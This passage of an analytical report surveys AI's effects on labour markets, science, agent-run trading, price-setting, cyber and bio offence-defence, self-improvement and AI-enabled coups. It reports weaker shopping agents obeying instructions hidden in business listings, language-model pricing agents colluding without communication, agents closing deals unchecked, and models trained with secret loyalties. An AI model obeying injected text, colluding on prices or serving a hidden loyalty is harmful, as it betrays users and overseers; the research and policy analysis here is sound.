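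*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. It compared workers with and without access to an AI tool for writing cover letters, before and after the tool's launch. Access made letters fit the job description more closely. It also raised a worker's chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by 5.2%, although this estimate is much less certain. Across the market, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 52% after the launch. It fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell them apart from the others.

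Employers began to rely more on reputation scores, which summarise a worker's past jobs on the site. That may have made it harder for newcomers to get their first job. But Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs were filled, how many were completed or how much the jobs paid. If the tool won its users more callbacks, other workers probably got fewer. The data end five months after the launch, so they can't rule out slower changes.

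Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, followed coding jobs on the same site for longer, from January 2021 to July 2024, covering about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications. They had a language model score the application letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer had understood the task. Before the release of ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who took more trouble over their letters were also more likely then to complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailored letters much less, and the letters no longer predicted who would finish.

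The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Employers filled about the same share of jobs as before, so each application was less than half as likely to succeed.

To estimate the effect of losing the information in letters, Galdin and Silbert built an economic model of the market before ChatGPT and then removed the letters from it. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. The combined benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because nobody had to spend time writing letters. These predictions assume that letters reveal nothing at all, which is more extreme than anything the data show directly.

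A more capable assistant could make letters even less informative. It could also help the employer, for example by checking the past work of all 63 applicants, which no one would do by hand for a $100 job. The Freelancer studies measured what happened when applicants got a new tool, so they can't show how the market would work if both sides had excellent tools.

### More papers than people can check

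Scientists have a similar problem with the number of papers submitted to arXiv, a website that publishes papers before peer review, once volunteer moderators have checked that they are suitable. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

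On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while the site works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation. Authors submitted a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the cap, so the record doesn't show that the cap failed. But a limit on each author can't do much to reduce the total if more people are submitting.

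An author who posts a weak paper gets another publication, while other people bear most of the burden. According to IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a few authors were delaying good papers by days or weeks by submitting large numbers of poor ones.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. For 2027, its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more if they did nothing. They limited authors to five papers each, made submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. STOC still lists 1,665 papers, about twice as many as before. ICLR, a machine-learning conference without those rules, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year.

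These are only counts, and some of the growth would have happened without AI. The counts also include real benefits. The STOC committee writes that AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems, but that authors no longer have to understand the problem or why anyone cares about it. Other researchers may then have a theorem but nobody to ask about it. Better AI could relieve part of the congestion, and the committee lets reviewers use it too. If a computer can check a proof, a referee doesn't have to spend weeks looking for errors. Someone still has to decide which of 1,665 papers deserve an audience, and giving one paper a talk leaves less time for the others.

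### What scientists choose to study

AI may also influence which questions scientists work on. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by Nature, identified about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

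Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculating how widely samples of points spread out. The typical spread of AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, as if many people were responding to one famous result without reading each other's work. Much of the narrowing seems related to the availability of data, since scientists use AI most where data are plentiful.

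This doesn't necessarily mean that science as a whole covers less ground. Suppose ten biologists use AI to write extra papers on a popular gene while continuing all their other work. The AI papers will cover a narrower range of subjects than the rest, but no subject will have lost researchers. Science becomes narrower only if the ten give up work on less common subjects to study the popular gene. The comparison can't show which of these happened.

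Hao and colleagues also acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect. The advantages persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious people may still have been quicker to take up AI. Most of the data predate language models, and the "AI" in these papers is often a program that classifies images or finds patterns in a table. A system that could design its own experiments might depend less on existing data.

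AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take years, so biologists used to have little information about the structure of many proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins whose structure was already known. Laboratories continued to determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate. Hill and Stein have not yet found a similar shift in the early stages of drug development.

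If scientists choose subjects that have data, an AI system that fills gaps in the data can lead them to study neglected ones. Making AlphaFold's predictions available to everyone helped. If each biologist had kept a private set, many would have had to repeat the same work.

### Agents that bargain for people

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a small market among its own staff to see how well AI agents could trade for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without checking with the volunteers, and one bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already had. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the volunteers handed over the actual goods.

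The company also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals were not carried out. In two of the four versions, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, instead. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and for $65, to the same person, when Opus was.

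The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people surveyed who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Users also couldn't make up the difference by telling their agents to bargain hard, which had no measurable effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for what the owner had asked for.

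As a group, the volunteers gained from the market. They got rid of things they didn't want, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The better model mostly changed how they divided the gains. The trial was small and friendly, and the volunteers worked for the company that made the agents. Still, the result weakens the argument that competition between AI companies will protect users, because people won't leave a company over a disadvantage they can't see.

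Other experiments differ on how much a better agent helps. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer purchases and found that buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated deals between suppliers and retailers and found that a more capable buyer's agent could leave its owner with less. GPT-5.2 reached more balanced agreements, which gave the seller a larger share. A developer could presumably train a model to bargain for a larger or smaller share, so results may depend on the developer's decisions as well as the model's ability.

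Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested entire markets. In their larger simulations, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or contractors, all of them invented. A customer gained

U = V · F − P

where V is the value of having the request met and P is the price. F is 1 if the customer gets everything they asked for and 0 if anything is missing, so a cheap dinner without the promised parking counts as a loss. When the search system supplied the three best matches for each request, agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain that customers could have achieved. They did this by asking businesses about prices and details that the search listings left out.

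The agents did worse with an ordinary search engine, and worse still when it returned more results. When Claude Sonnet 4 received 100 results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 65%, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Every model also usually accepted the first offer it received, at rates between 60% and 100%. That may be a sensible way for one customer to save time, but if everybody's agent does it, a restaurant gains more by replying a second sooner than by cooking better food or lowering its prices.

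That fault is weak evidence about much better agents, because it should be easy to fix by making the agent wait for three offers. The price gap in Anthropic's trial may last longer, since it came from the difference between two models, and some agents could stay far ahead of others even as all of them improve. Bansal and colleagues also note that no participant in their markets learned from experience. The worst effects may appear only after the other side has had time to adapt, as Trivedi and colleagues argued about restaurant bookings.

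Weaker agents were also easier to trick. When a business hid false instructions in its description telling agents to choose it over its rivals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored them, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent all their payments to that business. Someone who runs a small model at home for privacy might therefore need extra protection when using it to shop.

Agents may help users more against the companies that run online markets than against each other. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that richer people's agents might come to dominate poorer people's, but points out that platforms already have enormous power over their users, which agents could greatly reduce. For example, a booking site can charge hotels high commissions because travellers don't want to search hundreds of hotels' own websites, but an agent could do that search for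 them.

### When pricing programs stop competing

A pricing agent can serve its owner well and still leave every customer worse off. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $100 a day when both charge a high price and $60 when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns $150 that day, but the other cuts its price too the next morning, and both earn $60 a day from then on.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the agent values future profit. If it values each day's profit at 90% of the previous day's, keeping the price high is worth $1,000 to it and undercutting only $690. Two such agents can keep prices high without communicating. If it values each day's profit at half the previous day's, undercutting is worth $210 and keeping the price high $200, so it will start a price war.

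*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for learning programs that come to set prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. The economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues demonstrated this in simulated markets in 2020 with programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions, keeps a running estimate of how much each earns in each situation, and gradually favours the best. Language models can do something similar. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves, even when they couldn't communicate directly.

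Real competitors may find it harder to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly used identical or nearly identical agents. In its model, agents that differ in patience have more trouble keeping prices high, because the less patient one has more to gain from undercutting. Personal agents could still be very alike. If both petrol stations rent their agent from the same company, the same model will set both prices.

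Customers' agents could restrain prices by checking every seller in town, but sellers can also learn to exploit those agents. *Institutional AI* cites work on shopping agents in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, learned to exploit the agents' biases in ways that harmed consumers. The experiments on collusion used simulated markets with few firms and no way for new competitors to enter. They show that collusion without communication is possible, but regulators would need data from real shops to find out how common it is.

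### Friends and advice

Brandtzaeg, the media researcher who doubts that personal agents will decentralise power, also has a hypothesis he calls "AI individualism". People used to get advice, information and company mostly from one another. If AI provides more of these, people may become more independent and their ties to each other may weaken.

A survey alone couldn't settle whether he is right. If it found that people who used AI as a companion were lonelier than others, that would fit his hypothesis, but the same link could appear even if AI had no effect on friendships. A girl who has just moved to a new town may start talking to a chatbot because she is lonely. The chatbot might even reduce her loneliness, and she would still report more of it than classmates who had never moved. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving a companion app to some students at random and comparing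 them with the others a year later.

Even that experiment could miss the effect on the group. If Ana asks her assistant for advice instead of phoning Ben, Ben loses a conversation too, even if he has no assistant. A study comparing users with non-users would count him as a non-user, and if he became lonelier, AI would look less harmful than it was. The same error could hide a benefit, such as Ana practising an apology with her assistant and then making up with him. Researchers would have to compare whole schools or towns with and without the app, and ask everyone in them about their friendships.

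## Balance of power: whether equal access keeps a society safe

A museum can find another way to choose an archivist, and a conference can limit how many papers each author submits, but an attack on the power grid or an engineered epidemic would be much harder to recover from. Zuckerberg's main safety argument is that wide access to superintelligence would protect people from such attacks, because every attacker would face many equally capable defenders.

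### What a balance requires

Whether equal access would keep a society safe depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend, given equal resources. A medieval town with good walls could hold out against an army much larger than its garrison. Two towns with nuclear missiles could not stop each other's missiles and could only threaten to fire back. That threat deters only an enemy who has something to lose and whom the victim can identify.

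Equal access would keep people safe if all of these were true:

- Attackers and defenders have assistants of comparable ability.
- Protecting something is no harder than attacking it.
- Defenders have time to respond before the damage is irreversible.
- No system gets so far ahead that all the others together can't restrain it.

Zuckerberg wants the police and the armed forces to have more computing power than ordinary users, so his plan doesn't rely entirely on comparable ability. This makes it more plausible, because police with better models could make up for attackers' natural advantage. But safety would then come partly from inequality, and a government with enough computing power to stop every terrorist could probably stop an opposition party too. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a defender.

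### When everyone can find security flaws

Zuckerberg's best example is computer security. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligence for security work, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they would find and repair weaknesses everywhere, and systems would be more secure than they are today.

A simple model shows when he would be right. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws. Its maker and a criminal both search for them with equally good assistants, and each independently finds a share *a* of the flaws. The chance that the criminal finds a particular flaw and the maker misses it is a(1 − a). The chance that the criminal ends up with at least one way in is therefore

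1 − (1 − a(1 − a))^100

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the criminal has a way in |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

As both sides improve together, the program first becomes less safe and then safer. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in a 2019 paper on how the offence-defence balance changes as both sides invest more. So Zuckerberg could be right about superintelligence even if weaker, though still very good, AI made software less secure for several years.

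The model leaves out factors that help each side. If the maker and the criminal use the same AI system, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a maker who searches before releasing the program can close most of them. The criminal benefits because programmers keep adding new code with new flaws, and because a flaw the maker has found is still dangerous until users install the fix.

### What happened in 2026

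People found more flaws in 2026. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software flaws by 13 November. Another database recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. In June 2026, forecasters still expected about 66,000 for the year. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to searches that used AI, although cataloguers also added some older flaws to the records.

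The number of published software flaws rose by 45% in the first half of the year, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%, according to *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026), a Russian summary of VulnCheck's data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concluded that, for now, the best models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

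One reason is that many of those searching for flaws were the software's own makers. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release of Firefox. Government defenders benefited too. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, Chichester, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that AI was finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

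These figures support Zuckerberg less strongly than they might seem to. In November, VulnCheck still put the share of flaws that attackers use at about 1.4%. If that share holds while the number of flaws doubles, the number that attackers use will double too. Attackers have also had little time to use flaws published in the autumn. Among flaws that attackers used, the median time between publication and first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

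Access was also unequal when these data were collected. Developers put safeguards on their public models to stop them from helping with cyberattacks, so most criminals did not have the same help as Mozilla's engineers. A low rate of attacks under those conditions can't show what would happen if everyone could use the best models without restrictions.

### Finding is faster than fixing

In May Anthropic reported about 23,000 potential flaws from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding security problems in other people's software. By the end of July, only 126 had led to entries in the public catalogue of flaws. KIberblick reports that VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 entries by 9 November. A maker can fix a flaw without publishing an entry, so these figures don't count repairs, and some of the findings may have been wrong. Still, the gap suggests that much work remains after a model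 reports a problem.

People do much of that work. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it. Help Net Security notes that dips in the number of published flaws are often due to people being ill or on holiday.

Better AI could do more of these jobs. For example, a village waterworks might run on control software from a company that has closed. Nobody will send it an update, but a capable assistant could find the flaws, rewrite the software and test it on a copy of the controls. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg argues that giving people these abilities helps to secure the "long tail" of such systems. He also expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", meaning that a computer could check a proof that a program does what its designers specified. Such proofs could rule out entire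 classes of attack, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

Until then, a security fix can help attackers, as when GLM-5.3 worked backwards from Firefox's fixes. Anyone who hasn't installed the update becomes easier to attack.

### A hardened network falls

The strongest evidence that attackers will also benefit comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in. In April the best model had only just managed to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December both Astra models could take over the strongly protected network without human help. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra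 succeeded in all 12 completed attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

AISI had spent five months building the network and had expected it to remain a challenge for much longer. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also says that many real networks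 may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI regards the results as a minimum and, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), sees no evidence that progress in these abilities will slow down.

A company could also spend $168 to attack its own network and repair whatever the model found. Zuckerberg has exactly this in mind, and it would be a bargain, but some organisations may not be able to make the repairs quickly enough. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, while a hospital with old equipment and two technicians may need months, however good its assistant is at finding problems.

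Defenders currently have some time to prepare because the most capable models reach the public with safeguards, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, come later. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Fakti.bg reports that British officials think open-weight models could match the Astra models' cyber abilities in 2027. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them, so anything still unrepaired by then will stay exposed.

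### Why biology may be different

When Mozilla repairs Firefox, it can send the update to every user overnight at almost no cost. Protecting people against a new virus is slower and more expensive, because scientists have to design and test a vaccine, manufacturers have to make billions of doses, and people have to agree to take them. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but British and American regulators did not authorise any Covid vaccine until December. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, one case would become a billion in about 90 days.

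The number of potential attackers matters more too. Suppose a billion people have an assistant that could help them make a deadly virus, and one in ten million wants to use one. That makes 100 attackers. If society stops each of them 99 times out of 100, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

To reduce it to 1%, society would have to stop each attacker about 9,999 times out of 10,000. A police force that prevented 99% of bank robberies would be doing very well, because a town can survive the occasional robbery, but that rate might not be enough for pandemics, since the town might not survive even an occasional one.

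Zuckerberg thinks this danger calls for humility, since there are few precedents. He points out that people have been able to make harmful substances for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He also expects dangerous materials to be easier to control than knowledge, which is reasonable because an assistant's instructions are of little use to someone who can't get the ingredients.

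The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a reason to doubt that this record will last. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders wanted to end the world and tried several times to use chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people, but their attacks did much less damage than they had hoped. In Nielsen's view, groups like this have mostly failed because they weren't very competent, and a superintelligence could supply the competence they lacked.

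An assistant might refuse to help them, as today's commercial models generally do. But an assistant that faithfully served a cult's leader would meet Zuckerberg's definition of alignment, and only the "legal and safety boundaries" he adds to that definition would stop it. In this case, restricting the user would protect everyone else, and a balance of power between users would add very little protection.

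Restrictions are also harder to maintain on models that people can alter. Nielsen cites research by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars training an open-weight model to be much more helpful with pandemic agents. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. AISI found that this worked on open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

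Some biological defences work against threats nobody has identified yet. Air filters and good masks remove airborne germs of every kind, and a city can have them in place before an outbreak. If every school and office had hospital-grade air, a new virus would spread more slowly and scientists would have longer to develop a vaccine. But a superintelligence can't replace the ventilation in a million buildings as quickly as it can update their computers.

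### When one system improves itself

Even if defence were easier than attack everywhere, the balance would fail if one system became more powerful than all the others combined. That could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that each gain speeds up the next. Zuckerberg describes this danger himself, writing that a self-improving system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. Such a system might then exceed the combined power of all the others while running on only a fraction of the world's computers.

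The fraction could be very small. Suppose the system has a share *f* of the world's computing power and uses it *g* times as efficiently as everyone else. It matches everyone else combined when

f · g = 1 − f, which means f = 1/(1 + g)

With a hundredfold advantage, about 1% of the world's computing power would be enough.

Zuckerberg's remedy is for laboratories to build more data centres and commit most of their computing power to people's own goals. But directing most of the chips may not give people most of the intelligence. If people directed 70% of the chips and a self-improving system used the other 30% a hundred times as efficiently, the system would have about 43 times as much effective computing power as they did.

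The remedy could work if improvements reached everyone quickly. Many would be software, which a laboratory could copy to every personal assistant in a day. With 30% of the chips, the self-improving system would have more effective computing power than everyone else combined only while it was more than 2.3 times as efficient. Whether a delay in sharing improvements would give it that lead depends on the speed of progress. Suppose laboratories shared each improvement after four weeks. If efficiency doubled every four weeks, the system would be twice as efficient, and people would keep the majority of effective computing power. If efficiency doubled every week, the system would be 16 times as efficient, and they would lose it.

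Zuckerberg observes that competitors now copy innovations within months, which is good evidence that a balance can exist at today's pace. He also suggests that several laboratories might achieve self-improvement at around the same time, so their systems could check one another. But he admits that there is no clear reason to expect a superintelligence to be benevolent if people don't direct it. Having several systems wouldn't help if they found it easier to make a deal with one another than to protect people.

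The laboratories would also have an incentive to break their commitment, since by Zuckerberg's account any that held back from self-improvement would fall behind. If five laboratories promised to use no more than 30% of their computing power for self-improvement, one that secretly used 60% could overtake the others, and each would worry that another was already doing so. The promise would need inspectors or some other way of checking what happens inside a data centre.

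The arithmetic may overstate the danger. Nobody knows whether a hundredfold gain is possible, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A hundred times as much thinking also doesn't bring a hundred times as much power, because a system that designs a better chip still has to wait for a factory to make it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) predicts that superintelligence will remove many of the bottlenecks that slow science today, but that new ones will replace them. These delays would give others time to catch up, but they would protect less against a system that tried to steal money or break into computers, since it could do either without a factory.

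### Whether defence can stay ahead

Zuckerberg assumes defence wins in the long run. In a 2019 paper, Nick Bostrom examined what would happen if it didn't. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. A few people would soon destroy cities, even if almost everyone else behaved well.

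Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. Bostrom considered much stronger policing, including constant surveillance, and effective world government as possible solutions, but acknowledged that both could lead to tyranny. His argument assumes that some possible technology would cause this devastation under current governance, and that people are likely to invent it. If so, giving everyone a superintelligence would greatly speed up invention and make each new technology available to everyone at once.

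Nobody can show in advance that the premise is true. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". He believes people will probably discover one, but accepts that his view rests partly on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists find the idea more plausible than economists do because they have a better sense of how much power matter may contain. Experts have been wrong about such possibilities before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

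Nielsen also points out that how dangerous a technology is can depend on the world it arrives in. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune. Missiles would be much less dangerous if people had developed a reliable missile shield first. The order in which technologies are invented can therefore matter as much as which ones are invented.

In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, a strategy based on this idea. People would hurry to develop protective technologies, such as secure software, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks, rather than speed up or slow down all technology. He prefers defences that don't need a central authority, since giving one body total control in order to protect society would itself be dangerous.

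Defensive acceleration offers the most promising version of Zuckerberg's plan, because it treats the advantage of defence as something people have to create. It works only if they can create that advantage in every area where an attack would be catastrophic. Excellent computer security and clean air would not help against a third threat that nobody had thought of. Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In 2025 he suggested that countries prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, to gain time if AI became too dangerous.

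### Why obedient machines may not be enough

Nielsen thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives to whoever directs it. Many researchers hope to prevent a catastrophe by making AI systems do what their makers or users want, but an entirely obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm if it obeyed a dictator or a doomsday cult. Nielsen adds that alignment research speeds up the arrival of dangerous abilities, because it makes AI more useful and therefore more profitable. Companies will pay for an assistant that follows instructions, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against what other people's assistants might do.

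Nielsen's argument depends on the premise that superintelligence will create dangers faster than institutions can respond. He accepts that people have usually dealt with the harms of new technology as they arose, and he expects this to keep working in the short term. If he is wrong about the speed, obedient assistants would be a great benefit, and people could deal with their misuse much as they deal with the misuse of cars.

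Even if he is right, a superintelligence that could discover a recipe for ruin could probably also recognise when research was heading towards one. A system designed to avoid dangerous lines of research might therefore be safer than human scientists, who often can't tell where their work will lead. But such a system would have to put humanity's interests above its user's wishes, and somebody would have to prevent everyone else from building systems without that restriction.

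### The case for a single ruler, and against it

Some people who fear widespread access conclude that the least dangerous of the likely outcomes might be a superintelligence that obeys a single person or a small group. They don't claim that this would be good in itself, and often say they would prefer that nobody build such a system yet.

The argument against relying on equal access starts from the premise that at least one kind of attack will be easier than defence. If a billion people have systems that can invent weapons and build better AI, peace requires defenders to win against every kind of weapon anyone invents. The alternative is to watch what everyone does with their computers and workshops, but whoever ran that surveillance would have the concentrated power that wide distribution was supposed to prevent.

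They then argue that an absolute ruler might not be so terrible. Past rulers lived in fear of being overthrown, needed their subjects' labour and received bad advice from frightened courtiers. Many deaths under dictators came from famines that the rulers caused through incompetence. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing and could get an honest answer to any question. Most people feel more goodwill than malice towards others, so such a ruler would probably be generous. The ruler would also have centuries to become wiser.

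This part of the argument depends on the premise that cruelty comes mostly from insecurity and scarcity, and there is a lot of evidence against it. King Leopold II of Belgium governed as a constitutional monarch at home, where parliament and the courts limited his power. In the Congo, where his subjects had no such protection, his officials used forced labour and mutilation to extract rubber. The biggest difference between the two countries was how much power his subjects had. A defender of one-person rule can answer that Leopold wanted money, which a ruler with a superintelligence would not need. But a ruler who needed nothing from people would also have no practical reason to keep them alive.

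A superintelligent adviser might not help much either. Rulers often prefer advisers who agree with them, and this ruler could order the adviser to agree. Even secure, wealthy people worry about status or about what others believe. A well-meaning ruler with strong religious or political convictions could force them on everybody, and nobody could vote the ruler out after a mistake.

The ruler would not be a typical person either. Even if 95 people in 100 would use absolute power well, the other five might be overrepresented among those who fought hardest to get it. A society with many small attackers faces many possible disasters, some of which it could survive, while a society with one ruler faces a single possible disaster but has no way to recover if the ruler is cruel.

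Those who favour wide distribution expect defences to improve along with weapons. Someone in a basement might design an assassination drone, but police with larger computers would design something to shoot it down. Small groups could then resist an oppressive government without being able to threaten the world. This depends on defenders keeping up in every dangerous area. The 2026 evidence makes that plausible for software, where makers can look for flaws before attackers do and repair every copy, but not for biology.

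Both sides also assume that a superintelligence would obey its owner. If it wouldn't, owning one would give no power to a generous single ruler or to a billion users meant to keep each other in check.

### Coups without soldiers

The choice between everyone and one person leaves out how a small group might come to rule. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their argument depends on the premise that AI could replace the people whose cooperation anyone seizing power has always needed. In August 1991, hardline officials tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If the plotters had had machines that obeyed them, they wouldn't have needed the soldiers' cooperation.

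Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could order that military AI systems obey him instead of the law. An executive or engineer at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that loyalty might pass to later models if the company used the first one to build them. A small group could also keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover while everyone else had much weaker ones.

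These dangers support Zuckerberg's worry about concentration, but they also show why giving everyone an assistant might not be enough. If Meta had trained a secret loyalty into its model, a billion people could have assistants that helped them every day and then all failed them at once. To protect against this, outsiders would have to examine how the company trained the model.

Zuckerberg's proposal to give the government partly trained models early could make a coup easier. He might also allow it "some period of advantage in using advanced systems". The government could use that time to repair the power grid, but a president could also use it to try to stay in office illegally. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies and training AI systems to refuse to help with coups. On that principle, if the army got a new model early, the legislature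 and the courts would need to get it at the same time.

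## Human leverage: whether people with assistants still matter to institutions

The Soviet soldiers who refused to storm the parliament building in 1991 had leverage because the coup plotters needed them. Many people have a milder form of this leverage. A city listens to its bus drivers partly because they can stop the buses. If the city switches to self-driving buses, each driver may still have a loyal, superintelligent assistant that can draft excellent demands, but the city loses nothing by ignoring those demands.

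Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that nearly everyone could end up in the drivers' position, even if there is no coup and every AI system obeys its user.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A coffee company needs people to grow, ship and pour the coffee, and it needs customers, who mostly get their money by working.

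Governments need people too. A government that wants a skilled workforce and a willing army has a reason to build schools and grant rights, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Ideas spread when people repeat them, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

AI could then replace people in all these roles, even if nobody wants the overall result. Companies that wait for a human to approve every decision lose business to companies that don't, and governments fear falling behind rivals that automate. As automation spreads, wages buy a smaller share of what the economy produces. More tax revenue comes from AI profits, and police forces employ fewer people who could refuse an order. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of the content that circulates, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy followers.

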